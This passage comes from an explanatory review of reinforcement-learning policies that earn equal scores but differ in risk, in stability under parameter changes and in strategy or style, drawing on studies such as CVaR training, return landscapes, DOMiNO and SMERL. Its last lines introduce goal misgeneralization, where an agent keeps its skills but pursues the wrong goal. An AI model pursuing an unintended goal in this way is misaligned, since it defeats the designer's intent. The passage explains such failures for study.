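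For an undiscounted utility, the reward at each step can simply be the increase in the utility of the running total. These rewards add up to the utility of the final total, apart from a constant. In the coin example, a square-root reward of this kind gives the single-toss policy a score of 1.58 and the ten-toss policy 2.20, so the two no longer tie. The reward is Markov on the enlarged state but not on the original one, so it does not conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem.

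CVaR takes an extra step because nobody knows in advance which runs will be among the worst. A standard formula gets around this with a threshold t:

CVaR = max over t of { t − (average shortfall below t) / α }

For courier B and α = 0.5, the best threshold is 12.5. The average shortfall is 0.2 × 12.5 = 2.5, and 12.5 − 2.5/0.5 = 7.5, as before. Once t is fixed, the agent only has to keep its average shortfall small, which requires knowing how far its running total is from t. Bäuerle and Ott introduced stock in 2011 to give the agent this information.

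Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a learning agent on these ideas. Once trained, the same agent could finish the video game Pong with various requested scores, depending on the stock it started with. For some objectives, however, the ordinary method of calculating one average value per state fails even with the stock, and the algorithm has to track the whole return distribution.

The objection is right in principle, since a designer who thinks of risk can usually include it. But the coin policies still tie on the original score, whatever rewards the designer assigns to the two actions. Tracking the running total also gives the agent many more situations to learn about, because the total can take any value. Godbout and Durand report that researchers consider such methods inefficient for this reason and have favored tracking a risk level between 0 and 1 instead.

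In a 2023 study, Hau and colleagues found environments where this less computationally demanding method returned a policy that wasn't optimal. Godbout and Durand trace the error to how the method evaluates policies. It calculates a pessimistic value at each step, but the steps may imply contradictory assumptions about which complete runs belong to the worst share, so the calculated value can be higher than the policy's true CVaR. Godbout and Durand also construct an environment where no single policy of this kind is optimal at every starting risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution a user needs.

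### How much trained policies vary

Flageat and colleagues measured the spread of returns in two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. They trained each algorithm with ten random seeds and ran each finished policy 256 times. In separate tests, they varied only the robot's starting position or added noise to its actions, observations or rewards. They used the same noise in training and testing. They also added noise to the policy's parameters, which tests stability.

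Two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, are widely used and learn from the reward at each step. Evolution strategies (ES) instead try many random variations of a policy's parameters and move toward those with higher total reward. The researchers added their own version, R-ES, which runs each variation 32 times and gives equal weight to a high average and a low standard deviation.

Spread is measured by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between each run's return and the median return. Half of the runs therefore fall within one MAD of the median return. The table gives the average return with the MAD in parentheses, both averaged over the middle half of the ten seeds.

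| Robot and source of variation | ES | R-ES | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, actions | 4,349 (0.87) | 4,790 (0.55) | 6,752 (119) | 5,003 (108) |
| Ant, starting position | 5,306 (0.31) | 5,156 (0.11) | 7,269 (1.70) | 4,796 (0.74) |
| Ant, observations | 4,594 (0.72) | 4,644 (0.15) | −184 (56) | 158 (144) |
| Ant, rewards | 5,234 (0.34) | 5,345 (0.10) | 8,116 (78) | 5,917 (80) |
| HalfCheetah, actions | 2,213 (182) | 2,819 (134) | 4,701 (210) | 3,462 (139) |
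| HalfCheetah, starting position | 2,457 (154) | 2,450 (100) | 5,656 (151) | 3,400 (100) |
| HalfCheetah, observations | 2,782 (193) | 2,947 (127) | 2,505 (280) | 2,858 (230) |
| HalfCheetah, rewards | 2,349 (184) | 3,200 (129) | 5,622 (207) | 3,217 (141) |

Among the rows with a large difference in spread, the first is the closest to a tie in average return. TD3 and R-ES differ by about 4% on that measure, but TD3's MAD is almost 200 times as large. A ranking by average return would put TD3 slightly ahead without showing the difference in spread.

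On Ant, the evolution strategies gave steadier policies under every kind of noise. On HalfCheetah they did not, and plain ES had a larger MAD than TD3 in three of the four rows. Flageat and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the evolution strategies were steadier under every kind of noise, without making an exception for HalfCheetah.

The steadier policies often earned less. In every row except those with observation noise, SAC had the highest average and R-ES earned 29% to 57% less. Under observation noise, R-ES had both the highest average and the smallest spread on both robots, while SAC and TD3 earned almost nothing on Ant.

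SAC and R-ES differ in many ways besides whether they optimize for less spread, so ES, which is much more like R-ES, is a better comparison. R-ES had a smaller MAD than ES in all eight rows. It earned more reward in six of them and at most about 3% less in the other two, so optimizing for less spread sacrificed little reward in this experiment. The 32 runs per variation may account for some of the benefit, because they also give R-ES a more accurate estimate of the average.

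To choose between a high average and a small spread, Flageat and colleagues recommend a lower confidence bound:

LCB = average return − α × MAD

Here α is a weight that the user picks after training, unrelated to the α in CVaR. At α = 0 the bound is the ordinary score. With action noise on Ant, R-ES has a higher bound than TD3 once α exceeds about 2, and a higher bound than SAC once α exceeds about 16. The published comparison used α = 2,000 for Ant, which makes the bound depend almost entirely on the spread. SAC's bound is about −232,000 at that weight, although its average return was 6,752. A user would probably want a much smaller weight.

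A more serious problem with the MAD as a measure of risk is that it can miss rare failures. Courier B's median return is 12.5, and 80% of its runs return exactly that, so its MAD is 0. Its lower confidence bound is therefore 10 for any α, the same as A's. The MAD also largely misses the failures of the breakfast robot that burns the eggs 15% of the time, because it depends almost entirely on how much the good breakfasts vary. Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because a few unusual runs barely affect it, but those runs can include the failures that make a policy risky.

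Flageat and colleagues also tried replacing the MAD with the standard deviation or the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The interquartile range is also 0 for courier B. The standard deviation and CVaR reflect rare failures, but only if there are enough runs for some to occur. With 256 runs, an estimate of the worst 1% is based on two or three runs.

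### Walking beside a cliff

People often use cliff walking, a standard exercise, to illustrate how equally good policies can differ in risk. An agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, losing 1 point per step. The squares between the corners are a cliff, and an agent that steps into it loses 100 points and returns to the start. One route runs along the cliff's edge, and another goes around by the top of the grid. Alami Chehboune, Llorente and colleagues (2022) cite these routes in *CAMEO* after saying that two policies can both be optimal while one takes more risk and finishes sooner.

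Both routes reach the goal, so they tie on a metric of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but their rewards differ. An agent that never makes a mistake scores −13 on the edge route, which takes 13 steps, and −17 on the safe route, which takes 17. Its scores have no spread on either route because it never falls.

The order reverses if the agent makes random moves. During training, agents usually pick a random action on some steps, often 10% of them, to discover its effects. At that rate, the safe route averages about −17 and the edge route between −25 and −40, according to the online lesson *Temporal Difference Learning*. The Q-learning algorithm still learns the edge route because it calculates the value of each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterward. Another algorithm, Sarsa, includes the random moves in its calculation and learns the safe route. Neither algorithm penalizes risk;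 they learn different routes because they estimate different averages.

With no random moves, the edge route scores 4 points higher than the safe route. With 10% random moves it scores lower, so at some rate in between the two average scores are equal. On the usual grid of four rows and twelve columns, a rough calculation puts that rate at about 1.5%. Only a measure of spread can then distinguish the routes. The agent falls off the cliff on about 4% of runs by the edge route and about 0.4% by the safe route, where it falls from the starting square beside the cliff.

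Granados and Pacheco trained agents on a similar ten-by-ten grid, where a move sends the agent to a random neighboring square 20% of the time. They changed only β, the parameter that sets the attitude to risk in the entropic objective. Agents with a negative β took a longer path away from the cliff, and agents with a positive β followed its edge. At β = −10, the calculated values became so extreme that the agent never reached its destination.

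### What it costs to train for lower risk

That failure is common with the entropic objective. Many algorithms that optimize it learn the average of e^(βG) directly. If β is −1 and a run returns 1,000, e^(βG) is e^(−1000), which a computer rounds to zero, and the agent gets no useful signal. Granados and Pacheco's algorithm, rsEAC, learns the logarithm of this average instead. It also rescales and limits each update so that extreme values don't dominate training.

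In tests with three simulated robots, running left earned the same reward as running right, except that beyond a certain point on one side, the reward included random noise with an average of zero. A robot that runs into the noise earns as much on average as one that runs the other way, but its reward varies far more. An agent that maximizes average reward has no reason to avoid the noisy side.

Agents trained with rsEAC spent little time in the noise. Their average returns were about as high as those of MVPI, an established risk-averse method, and higher on Ant. The comparison on these robots included only risk-averse methods, so we can't use it to measure how much average return agents lose by avoiding risk, relative to ordinary training. A simpler test, balancing a pole on a cart, gives some indication. Agents trained to seek risk and agents trained to avoid it both kept high average returns,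 as one would expect when a safe alternative with the same average exists. With rsEAC, updates can become unstable in some settings, and users have to tune β for each task.

Avoiding risk means giving up more reward when the safe behavior is less rewarding. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to maximize reward while keeping the CVaR of a safety measure, such as speed or contact with obstacles, within a limit. They compared the results in four navigation tasks with those of PPO, a standard algorithm, trained without a safety limit.

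| Task | Violations, PPO | Violations, risk-averse | Reward, PPO | Reward, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The risk-averse agents eliminated the violations but earned 89% less reward than PPO on Button, 35% less on Circle and 38% less on Goal. On Push they earned more. These are averages over only ten runs, and the PPO agents had no safety limit at all. An agent with an ordinary limit on its *average* violations would probably also have lost reward, so we can't tell from the table how much of the loss is due to risk aversion. Training also takes more computation, because the algorithm has to find a nearly optimal policy again each time it adjusts the threshold or the weight on the safety limit.

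Lee and colleagues keep each of those inner problems simple by measuring risk over single steps instead of whole runs. For a fixed threshold, each problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, which any standard algorithm can solve without tracking a running total. But a risk measure over single steps depends only on the occupancy measure. The policy that tosses one coin and the policy that tosses ten both earn 0 on half of their steps, so the worst fifth of their steps is identical. A company worried that all the bad steps will fall in the same run would need a risk measure over whole runs.

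## Stability: the same score with different tolerance of small changes

Courier D scores 10 points on every run, so no measure of risk distinguishes it from courier A, but it often fails after a slight change to its parameters. This can happen even when every run has the same start, the same weather and no random actions.

### Returns around a policy

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, studied this problem on simulated robots whose policies and physics contain no randomness. They write R(θ) for the return that a policy with parameters θ earns from one fixed starting state. The *return landscape* is this function over all possible parameters, with the return as the height. A policy on a plateau keeps its return after a small change to its parameters in any direction. Another policy with the same return may be near a cliff, where a small change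 in some direction sharply lowers the return.

Training provides a natural size for the step. Many algorithms calculate each update from a small random batch of past experience, so the next update could change a policy in many slightly different ways. Rahn and colleagues make copies of a policy, apply one update to each copy using a different batch, and record the returns. These returns form the *post-update return distribution*:

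R(u(θ, X))

Here u is the update rule and X is the random batch. Each updated policy earns the same return every time it runs, so all the spread comes from differences in parameters.

To measure how often an update ruins a policy, they use the *left-tail probability*, the chance that the return Y falls below half of its most common value:

LTP = P(0 ≤ Y < ½ · mode(Y))

Suppose the company applies 1,000 different updates to courier D. After 920 of them it still returns 10, and after the other 80 it never arrives and returns 0. The mean is 9.2 and the left-tail probability is 8%. Another courier might return 9.2 after every update, which gives the same mean but a left-tail probability of 0.

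### One update to a trained policy

Rahn and colleagues ran each of three algorithms (PPO, TD3 and SAC) 20 times and took ten policies from each run, for a total of 600. They applied 1,000 separate updates to every policy. Policies with similar mean returns differed widely in how much their returns varied across updates. Many of the return distributions had a long lower tail, and for some policies, roughly 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half its usual level.

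Two policies that SAC produced for Hopper, a one-legged robot, earned similar returns. One had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, and its post-update returns had a thick lower tail. The other hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and its post-update returns stayed close to their mean.

A policy's fragility can be harder to guess from its behavior than it was in that pair. Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to copy the actions of TD3 policies, and the copies earned similar returns to the originals. The correlation between the mean post-update returns of copies and originals was between 0.75 and 0.995 on four robots. For left-tail probability, it was 0.98 on HalfCheetah but only 0.22 on Walker2D, another two-legged robot. Policies that act much alike can therefore differ in stability, as couriers A and D do. However, the copies had a different update rule from the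 originals, which may explain part of the difference.

The failures are sudden. For each robot, Rahn and colleagues took ten TD3 policies with a left-tail probability above zero. For each policy, they compared a successful run after one update with a failing run after another. In nearly every pair, the robot collected reward at almost the same rate in both runs until it made a misstep in one. Walker2D then fell, which ended the run. A fall doesn't end HalfCheetah's runs, so it got stuck in a position that earned little reward, although it sometimes recovered. An update can therefore leave a robot's gait almost unchanged and still eliminate most of its return.

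### Why a tiny change can matter

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) explains how a small change in a policy's parameters can sharply change its return, even without randomness. A slightly different action puts the robot in a slightly different position, which changes its next action, and so on. In an unstable system, the gap between the original run and the altered one grows by a roughly constant factor at each step. If the gap grows faster than discounting shrinks the weight of later steps, the return can change so steeply with the parameters that it has no gradient for an algorithm to follow. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, growth of just over 1% per step is enough.

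In the paper's simplest example, the state is a number between −1 and 1, and the penalty at each step is the state's distance from zero. Suppose each step multiplies the state by 1.1 until it reaches the limit, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A run that starts at exactly zero stays there and incurs no penalty. A run that starts one millionth away reaches the limit after about 145 steps, and its total discounted penalty is about 26 out of a possible 100. Halving that penalty would require starting about 700 times closer to zero. The paper also proves a corresponding result for small changes to a policy's parameters.

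The theorem applies to endless runs. Over a limited number of steps, the return is smooth if the physics is smooth. Rahn and colleagues' runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, so their landscapes may be extremely steep in places without being truly fractal. But when they zoomed in twice on one rough neighborhood, they found a similar pattern each time. Someone deploying the robot has the same problem either way, because a small change can sharply reduce the return.

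### Paths to more stable policies

An unstable policy may have a more stable one within reach. Rahn and colleagues took pairs of TD3 policies with similar returns but different stability, and tested the policies on the straight line between them:

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

At α = 0.5, each parameter is the average of its values in the two policies. When the two policies came from different training runs, the return collapsed along much of the line. When they came from the same run, the return stayed high along the whole line and the landscape changed from rough to smooth, even though at least 100,000 training steps separated them. This is surprising, because averaging the weights of two neural networks would not obviously produce a policy that can make a robot walk.

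They then tested 500 pairs of each kind per robot and counted how often a policy on the line between the two policies earned less than 10% of the lower return in the pair. This happened far less often for pairs from the same run. Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specializes in one family of behaviors, and that averaging policies within a family does little harm.

Ordinary training doesn't necessarily move toward the smoother areas, so the paper adds a filter to TD3. Before accepting an update, the filter estimates the post-update return distributions of the current and proposed policies. It compares their CVaR, here the average of the worst 10% of returns, and rejects the update if the proposed policy's CVaR is too low. Left-tail probability would be a poor filter because a policy that always does badly has a left-tail probability of 0.

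After 40 updates, the filter had reduced left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 had, averaged over four robots. However, checking 40 updates would take at least 40,000 simulation runs if each estimate used 1,000 updated copies, as in the survey of 600 policies.

### Training for a narrower spread

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried to avoid this extra computation. PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict the average return from each state. They replaced it with a distributional critic, which predicts 51 quantiles of the return. These quantiles describe risk, meaning how returns vary between runs of a fixed policy. They hoped that discouraging extreme returns between runs would also make the policy less sensitive to updates.

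They calculated the predicted distribution's *skewness*, which measures how lopsided it is, and its *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy its tails are. In separate versions of the algorithm, they multiplied one of these by a weight and subtracted the result from the advantage, the number that determines how strongly PPO reinforces an action. The table gives the standard deviation of post-update returns, averaged over ten seeds. The "filter" column gives the results for Rahn and colleagues' procedure applied to PPO.

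| Robot | PPO | Filter | Distributional critic alone | With skewness penalty | With kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 98 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 288 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 142 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 227 | 196 |

The kurtosis penalty cut the spread by about 75% on both Walker2D and Hopper, at similar returns, but increased it by 56% on HalfCheetah. The distributional critic alone made Walker2D much less stable, so the improvement there came from the penalties.

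Jabs and colleagues attribute the HalfCheetah result to how well the critic's estimates track actual returns after an update. The correlation between them was 0.74 on HalfCheetah and between 0.20 and 0.50 on the other robots. They argue that ordinary PPO is stable and needs no correction if the critic is already accurate. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only one robot with a high correlation.

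It is also unclear why the penalties work. In the published formula, the penalty depends on the state but not on the action. Subtracting such a term from the advantage doesn't change the average direction of a basic policy-gradient update, because it affects all actions in that state equally. The penalties may work through another mechanism, such as PPO's limits on large updates.

### How far a policy can move

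In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) measured how much change policies from different training methods can tolerate. They added random noise to each group of weights in a network, in proportion to the group's overall magnitude, and tested 64 altered copies. The *neighborhood width* is the amount of noise at which half of the copies no longer solve the task. A width of 0.1 means that half of them fail when the noise is a tenth as large as the weights.

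They made these measurements in 13 settings, including balancing a pole and crossing a room, after training each agent on a series of changing tasks. The median width for evolution strategies was 3.9 times that for PPO. For a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of networks and keeps the best, it was 2.3 times. Variants of PPO had ratios between 1.2 and 2.0. The ratio for evolution strategies ranged from 2.2 to 5.7, depending on the thresholds used to define width.

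A likely reason is that evolution strategies score many altered copies of a policy during training, so a policy with a high return does poorly if its altered copies score badly. The genetic algorithm's results on MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, support this explanation. Its mutations had become so small that it no longer tested meaningfully different copies, and its neighborhoods were only about a third as wide as PPO's.

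Evolution strategies had a smaller stability advantage on harder problems. On Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles, 6% of the altered copies failed under noise of a fixed size for evolution strategies, compared with 7% for PPO and 28% for the genetic algorithm. On HalfCheetah, policies trained with evolution strategies changed their actions somewhat less under noise, but PPO and its variants earned higher returns.

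Random noise might be a poor substitute for real training updates, which follow a particular direction. Nisioti and colleagues checked this by moving PPO's policies along the path training took next. In the median setting, the policies stopped being able to do the task at the same distance as in random directions.

### When deployment changes the parameters

Developers often shrink a language model before releasing it, which changes its parameters. They may remove parts of the network (pruning) or store the parameters with fewer digits (quantization).

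Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning to shop on a simulated website, WebShop, and to do household tasks in a text-based environment, ALFWorld. They also developed a training method that adds noise to the network's internal channels, with less noise on the more sensitive ones. The table gives success rates on WebShop, averaged over three seeds.

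| Training | Unaltered | 6-bit quantization | 20% of channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.0% | 45.2% | 2.3% |
| Equal noise on every channel | 50.6% | 39.8% | 0.3% |
| Less noise on sensitive channels | 60.0% | 55.7% | 12.4% |

Before the changes, ordinary training and the new method differed by 3 points, less than the variation between seeds of the ordinary method. After quantization, they differed by more than 10. Adding equal noise everywhere didn't help, so training with noise is not enough by itself.

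Tolerance also depends on the task. On ALFWorld, the same quantization lowered the ordinary model's success rate only from 87.6% to 87.0%, while removing 20% of the channels lowered it to 41.7%. The paper contrasts this fragility with earlier findings that language models lose little from compression on single-turn tasks. But those findings come from different tasks, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause. In a long task, one wrong action early on can make the later steps fail.

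### When the world changes instead

A robot's policy usually keeps the same parameters when it moves from the simulator to the real world, but the floor friction, body weight or motor delay changes. A test that adds noise to the policy's parameters is therefore only indirect evidence of how the robot will perform.

Lee and Yoon (2025) argue in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that keeps its return after any small parameter change must also tolerate the action errors such changes produce. This doesn't cover errors in actions that barely respond to the parameters, because parameter noise won't show whether those errors would tip the robot over. Lee and Yoon give only an informal argument for robustness to changes in physics.

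Their simulations, which compare PPO with a version that uses *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), are more persuasive. At each update, SAM shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the return most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favors flat parts of the landscape. Sharpness in the table is the largest curvature of the landscape around the trained policy.

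| Robot | Training | Sharpness | Return, normal weight | Return, torso 20% heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 15,193 | 4,837 | 3,865 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO with SAM | 276 | 6,562 | 6,210 |
| Hopper | PPO | 131 | 3,215 | 1,556 |
| Hopper | PPO with SAM | 81 | 3,499 | 3,508 |
| Walker2D | PPO | 7,240 | 4,957 | 782 |
| Walker2D | PPO with SAM | 272 | 5,205 | 5,284 |

On Walker2D, the two methods' returns were within 5% of each other at normal weight. With the heavier torso, PPO lost 84% of its return and the SAM version lost none. For each robot, the flatter policy tolerated the extra weight better. The pattern is less consistent across robots. PPO's sharpest policy, on HalfCheetah, lost only 20% of its return, while its flattest, on Hopper, lost 52%. Sharpness may therefore help in choosing between policies for the same robot, but no single sharpness value shows that a policy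 is safe.

Training the agent against an opponent that disturbs it, an older method, can also produce this kind of tolerance, as flatness does. An agent trained this way lost about 1% of its return on Walker2D with the heavier torso, although it started from a lower return of 4,393.

Bochem, Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion Policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, found similar benefits with another algorithm. In simulations of Ant and a humanoid, their sharpness-aware policies tolerated action noise and friction changes better than ordinary ones. Training took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, and a stronger preference for flatness lowered the return under normal conditions. The researchers left tests on real hardware for future work.

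Nisioti and colleagues' results give limited support to the same conclusion. In 10 of 14 settings, evolution strategies, which had the widest neighborhoods, also did best on the next task before training on it. But no method could solve a new Kinetix puzzle without training. A wide neighborhood means that many similar policies solve the current task, but those policies may not solve a different one.

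There is much less evidence from real robots, but it does show that a simulator's score can be a poor guide to performance on hardware. In *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2022), the agent from the best random seed in simulation did relatively poorly on the physical robot. According to *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025), the choice among policies for a humanoid robot is largely ad hoc once the training reward has leveled off.

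*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to a real-world test of stability. The researchers trained a robot arm to insert a peg into a hole, using several random seeds. Some policies turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it, which worked in simulation but needed timing too precise for the real gripper. The researchers then added noise to each policy's actions in simulation and found that its success rate correlated well with performance on the real robot. This supports testing policies with small disturbances, although the researchers added the noise to the actions rather than the parameters.

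Rahn and colleagues suggest that rough landscapes may contribute to failures when policies move from simulation to reality, but they didn't test this. A direct test would measure the left-tail probabilities of policies with equal scores in simulation, then run them all on the same robot. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021), evaluating one policy on a manipulation task took 60 to 75 minutes of robot time. At that rate, testing 20 policies would take 20 to 25 hours.

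## Strategy and style: the same score by different behaviour

Courier C drives through the flower beds. This is a difference in how the robot does its job, and the parcel company would not detect it by measuring risk and stability.

### What the designer would pay for

Two policies with the same score can differ in strategy, the route they take to the reward, or in style, how they act along the way. Passing a pond on the left rather than the right is a difference of strategy, as is treating a patient with surgery rather than prolonged therapy (Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2019, *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*). Driving over flowers instead of beside them is a difference of style. The line is blurry, since a long enough detour around a flower bed becomes a different route. Where exactly it falls matters little compared with whether the designer cares about the difference.

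One way to find out is to show her both behaviors and ask whether she would pay to have one rather than the other. The parcel company probably wouldn't pay to have its robot pass the pond on the left. Someone in the office may prefer the view from that side, but that is a matter of taste. The company would pay to save the flowers, so the reward is missing a ranking between A and C.

The designer can also estimate the penalty missing from the reward by asking how many points the company would give up for a careful courier. Suppose the company prefers a careful courier that scores 9 to courier C, which scores 10, but prefers C to a careful courier that scores 7. The missing penalty is then between 1 and 3 points.

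The question is useful only if somebody has found both behaviours and the designer sees them in a situation where the difference has consequences.

### Searching for other ways to do the job

Training several times with different random seeds, the obvious way to find several policies, often produces the same policy or no good one. Masood and Doshi-Velez tried this on a small navigation task in which a barrier stood before the goal and the routes around either side were equally good. Ten restarts of PPO found only one of the two routes, and many runs never reached the goal.

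Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, instead made variety the objective and the score a constraint:

maximize Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ) subject to J(πᵢ) ≥ α J* for every i

Every policy must score at least α times the best score, J*, where α is usually 0.9. Diversity is measured using features, which are numbers that describe each situation, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. Each policy has a list of average feature values, ψ, and two policies count as different if these averages differ. If every state-action pair had its own feature, ψ would be the occupancy measure.

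The method adds policies one at a time. The first maximizes the task reward alone. Each later policy maximizes an extra reward for being unlike the earlier ones, while keeping at least 90% of the first policy's task score. A simulated dog trained this way learned several ways of standing on three legs. Without the extra reward, it stood on all four every time. In two tasks with a two-legged walker, all but one of the policies met the 90% minimum.

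An engineer who trains a robot to walk often dislikes the result, adjusts the reward and trains again. Zahavy and colleagues intended a set of policies to let her choose among several gaits after each attempt.

#### How DOMiNO works

A year later, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, trained all the policies at once. The method has five steps:

1. One neural network represents all n policies. It takes the number of a policy as an extra input, and the program draws that number at random at the start of each run.
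2. The program keeps a running average of the reward and the features for each policy.
3. For each policy i, it finds the policy j whose average features are closest.
4. It gives policy i a diversity reward of φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ), where φ(s, a) is the list of current features. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.
5. It mixes the diversity reward with the task reward. The weight on the task reward rises when the policy's score is below αJ* and falls when the score is above it. The first policy receives only the task reward, so its score provides the estimate of J*.

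Suppose the two features are the heights of the left and right feet. Policy i averages (0.1, 0.5) and its nearest neighbor averages (0.3, 0.3), so the difference is (−0.2, 0.2). Policy i earns 0.2 when its right foot is at height 1 and its left is on the ground, and −0.2 when the feet are reversed. It therefore learns to lift its right foot more, which takes it further from its neighbor. The formula in step 4 is the gradient of half the squared distance between the two averages, so it rewards policy i for moving its average directly away from its neighbor's.

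Another version multiplies the diversity reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest policy and ℓ₀ is the target distance. The factor is 0.875 at half the target distance, zero at the target, and negative beyond it, which draws the policies back together. A user can then set the required quality with α and the amount of variety with ℓ₀.

With α = 0.9, DOMiNO found ten ways for the walker to stand. It stood on both legs or on either one, held the free leg forward or backward, spread its legs, or stamped.

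Zahavy and colleagues then altered the walker's body or its physics, or repeatedly disabled two of its joints. After each change, they ran each of the ten policies ten times, kept the best one and ran it 40 more times. The chosen policy did about as well as a single policy trained in the ordinary way when the changes were small, and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward when they were large. Ten policies trained without a diversity reward did no better than one, apparently because training had found the same policy ten times. About 30 trial runs in total were enough to find a policy that beat the single one.

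#### What the search can miss

Policies found this way rarely get equal scores. The program puts more weight on diversity whenever a policy scores above the minimum, so scores probably end up close to that minimum. At α = 0.9, the parcel company would have to accept a score of 9, which would allow a courier that fails on one run in ten.

The effect of the share α also depends on where the scale starts. If the company gave every run an extra 90 points, the couriers' ranking wouldn't change, but the best score would be 100 and the limit 90, so a courier that never delivered anything would pass. A fixed margin below the best score avoids this problem.

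The choice of features also matters. If the only features were the courier's speed and heading, A and C would have the same averages, and no search based on those features would separate them. Zahavy and colleagues also tried features that the network had learned. The resulting policies had a diversity of 1.01, measured by joint positions and speeds, compared with 1.21 for policies trained directly on those measurements. This is encouraging for walkers, but a network trained on a reward with no term for flowers is unlikely to represent them.

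### Four ways to treat low blood pressure

Masood and Doshi-Velez applied a related method to records of 9,860 intensive-care stays in which patients had low blood pressure. Every half hour, a policy chooses one of 36 actions, each combining one of six doses of intravenous fluid with one of six doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

The researchers could not try the policies on patients, so they estimated each policy's score by reweighting the recorded stays according to how likely the policy was to have given the same treatment. The four policies each scored about 9.33, compared with 9.29 for the clinicians who had treated the patients.

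The policies differed in their doses. For one patient whose stay was plotted, the first policy nearly always chose a low dose of vasopressors with a medium dose of fluid. Two others were more aggressive and also gave weight to medium and high doses of vasopressors. All the policies concentrated treatment early in the stay.

Since the scores can't separate these policies, Masood and Doshi-Velez propose showing them to clinicians, who may know things the reward leaves out. In one of their examples, the choice between several small doses of a drug and a single large one may depend on whether the patient will remember to take the small ones. This is a good use of the designer's question, because an expert answers it. However, they report no clinician's opinion of the four policies, so the study shows that a search can find different treatments with similar estimated scores, but not yet that doctors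 would find the choice helpful.

The estimates also warrant some caution because they come from reweighting old records, which contain little evidence about treatments that doctors rarely gave. Training rewarded each policy for making the recorded treatments likely, which keeps it close to what doctors already did and may explain why its score is so similar to theirs.

### When the differences start to matter

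A clinician may object to a dose on sight. Other differences look harmless until conditions change.

#### A push, an obstacle or a broken motor

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained five policies in a single environment and then changed the environment. Their method is called structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning, or SMERL. During training, a second network looks at the robot's state and guesses which of the five policies is in control. The policy earns a bonus of

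log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that this network gives to the correct policy z in state s, and p is the probability of guessing it blindly, here 0.2. The bonus is zero if the state gives no clue, and about 1.6 if the network is certain and right. A policy receives it only when its return comes within 10% of what an ordinary agent earns, so it can't buy variety by doing the task badly.

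Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots, with an obstacle in the way, a brief force on one joint, or a temporary motor failure. They ran each of its five policies once, kept the one with the highest return, and ran that one five more times. SMERL did at least as well as ordinary training with either one policy or five, and usually better.

The returns of individual policies show how little the training score revealed. Three of the walker's five policies were within 0.4% of each other in training:

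| Force on one joint | Policy 2 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | 854.6 | 853.5 | 856.3 |
| 10 | 850.3 | 874.5 | 849.8 |
| 30 | 810.1 | 243.4 | 837.5 |
| 50 | 19.4 | 656.1 | 185.0 |
| 70 | 513.9 | 54.7 | 6.4 |
| 90 | 39.0 | 122.2 | 2.7 |

With a push force of 50, policy 4 earned 34 times as much reward as policy 2, but at 70, policy 2 earned far more. These results are from one training seed, and oddly, policy 2 did better under the stronger force. Perhaps the effect depends on when in the stride the push comes. I wouldn't read much into any single result, but the overall pattern is clear.

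Kumar and colleagues also prove that every near-optimal policy that doesn't act at random is the best policy in some altered version of the environment. This is easy to see if the alteration can include the reward, since the new reward could give 1 point for whatever the policy does and nothing for anything else. A designer therefore needs some idea of what might change before she can choose sensibly among these policies, and the result doesn't establish how likely any alteration is.

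SMERL's set of policies won't include the best way to handle a change if that way would have scored poorly in training, and in most of the tests every method failed under the largest disturbances. Zahavy and colleagues later found SMERL hard to tune. A bonus weight that produced variety in a set of ten policies produced none in sets of other sizes, although with a suitable weight SMERL did about as well as DOMiNO.

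#### A coin in a different place

The robots in these tests lost reward because they could no longer do the task. An agent can also keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

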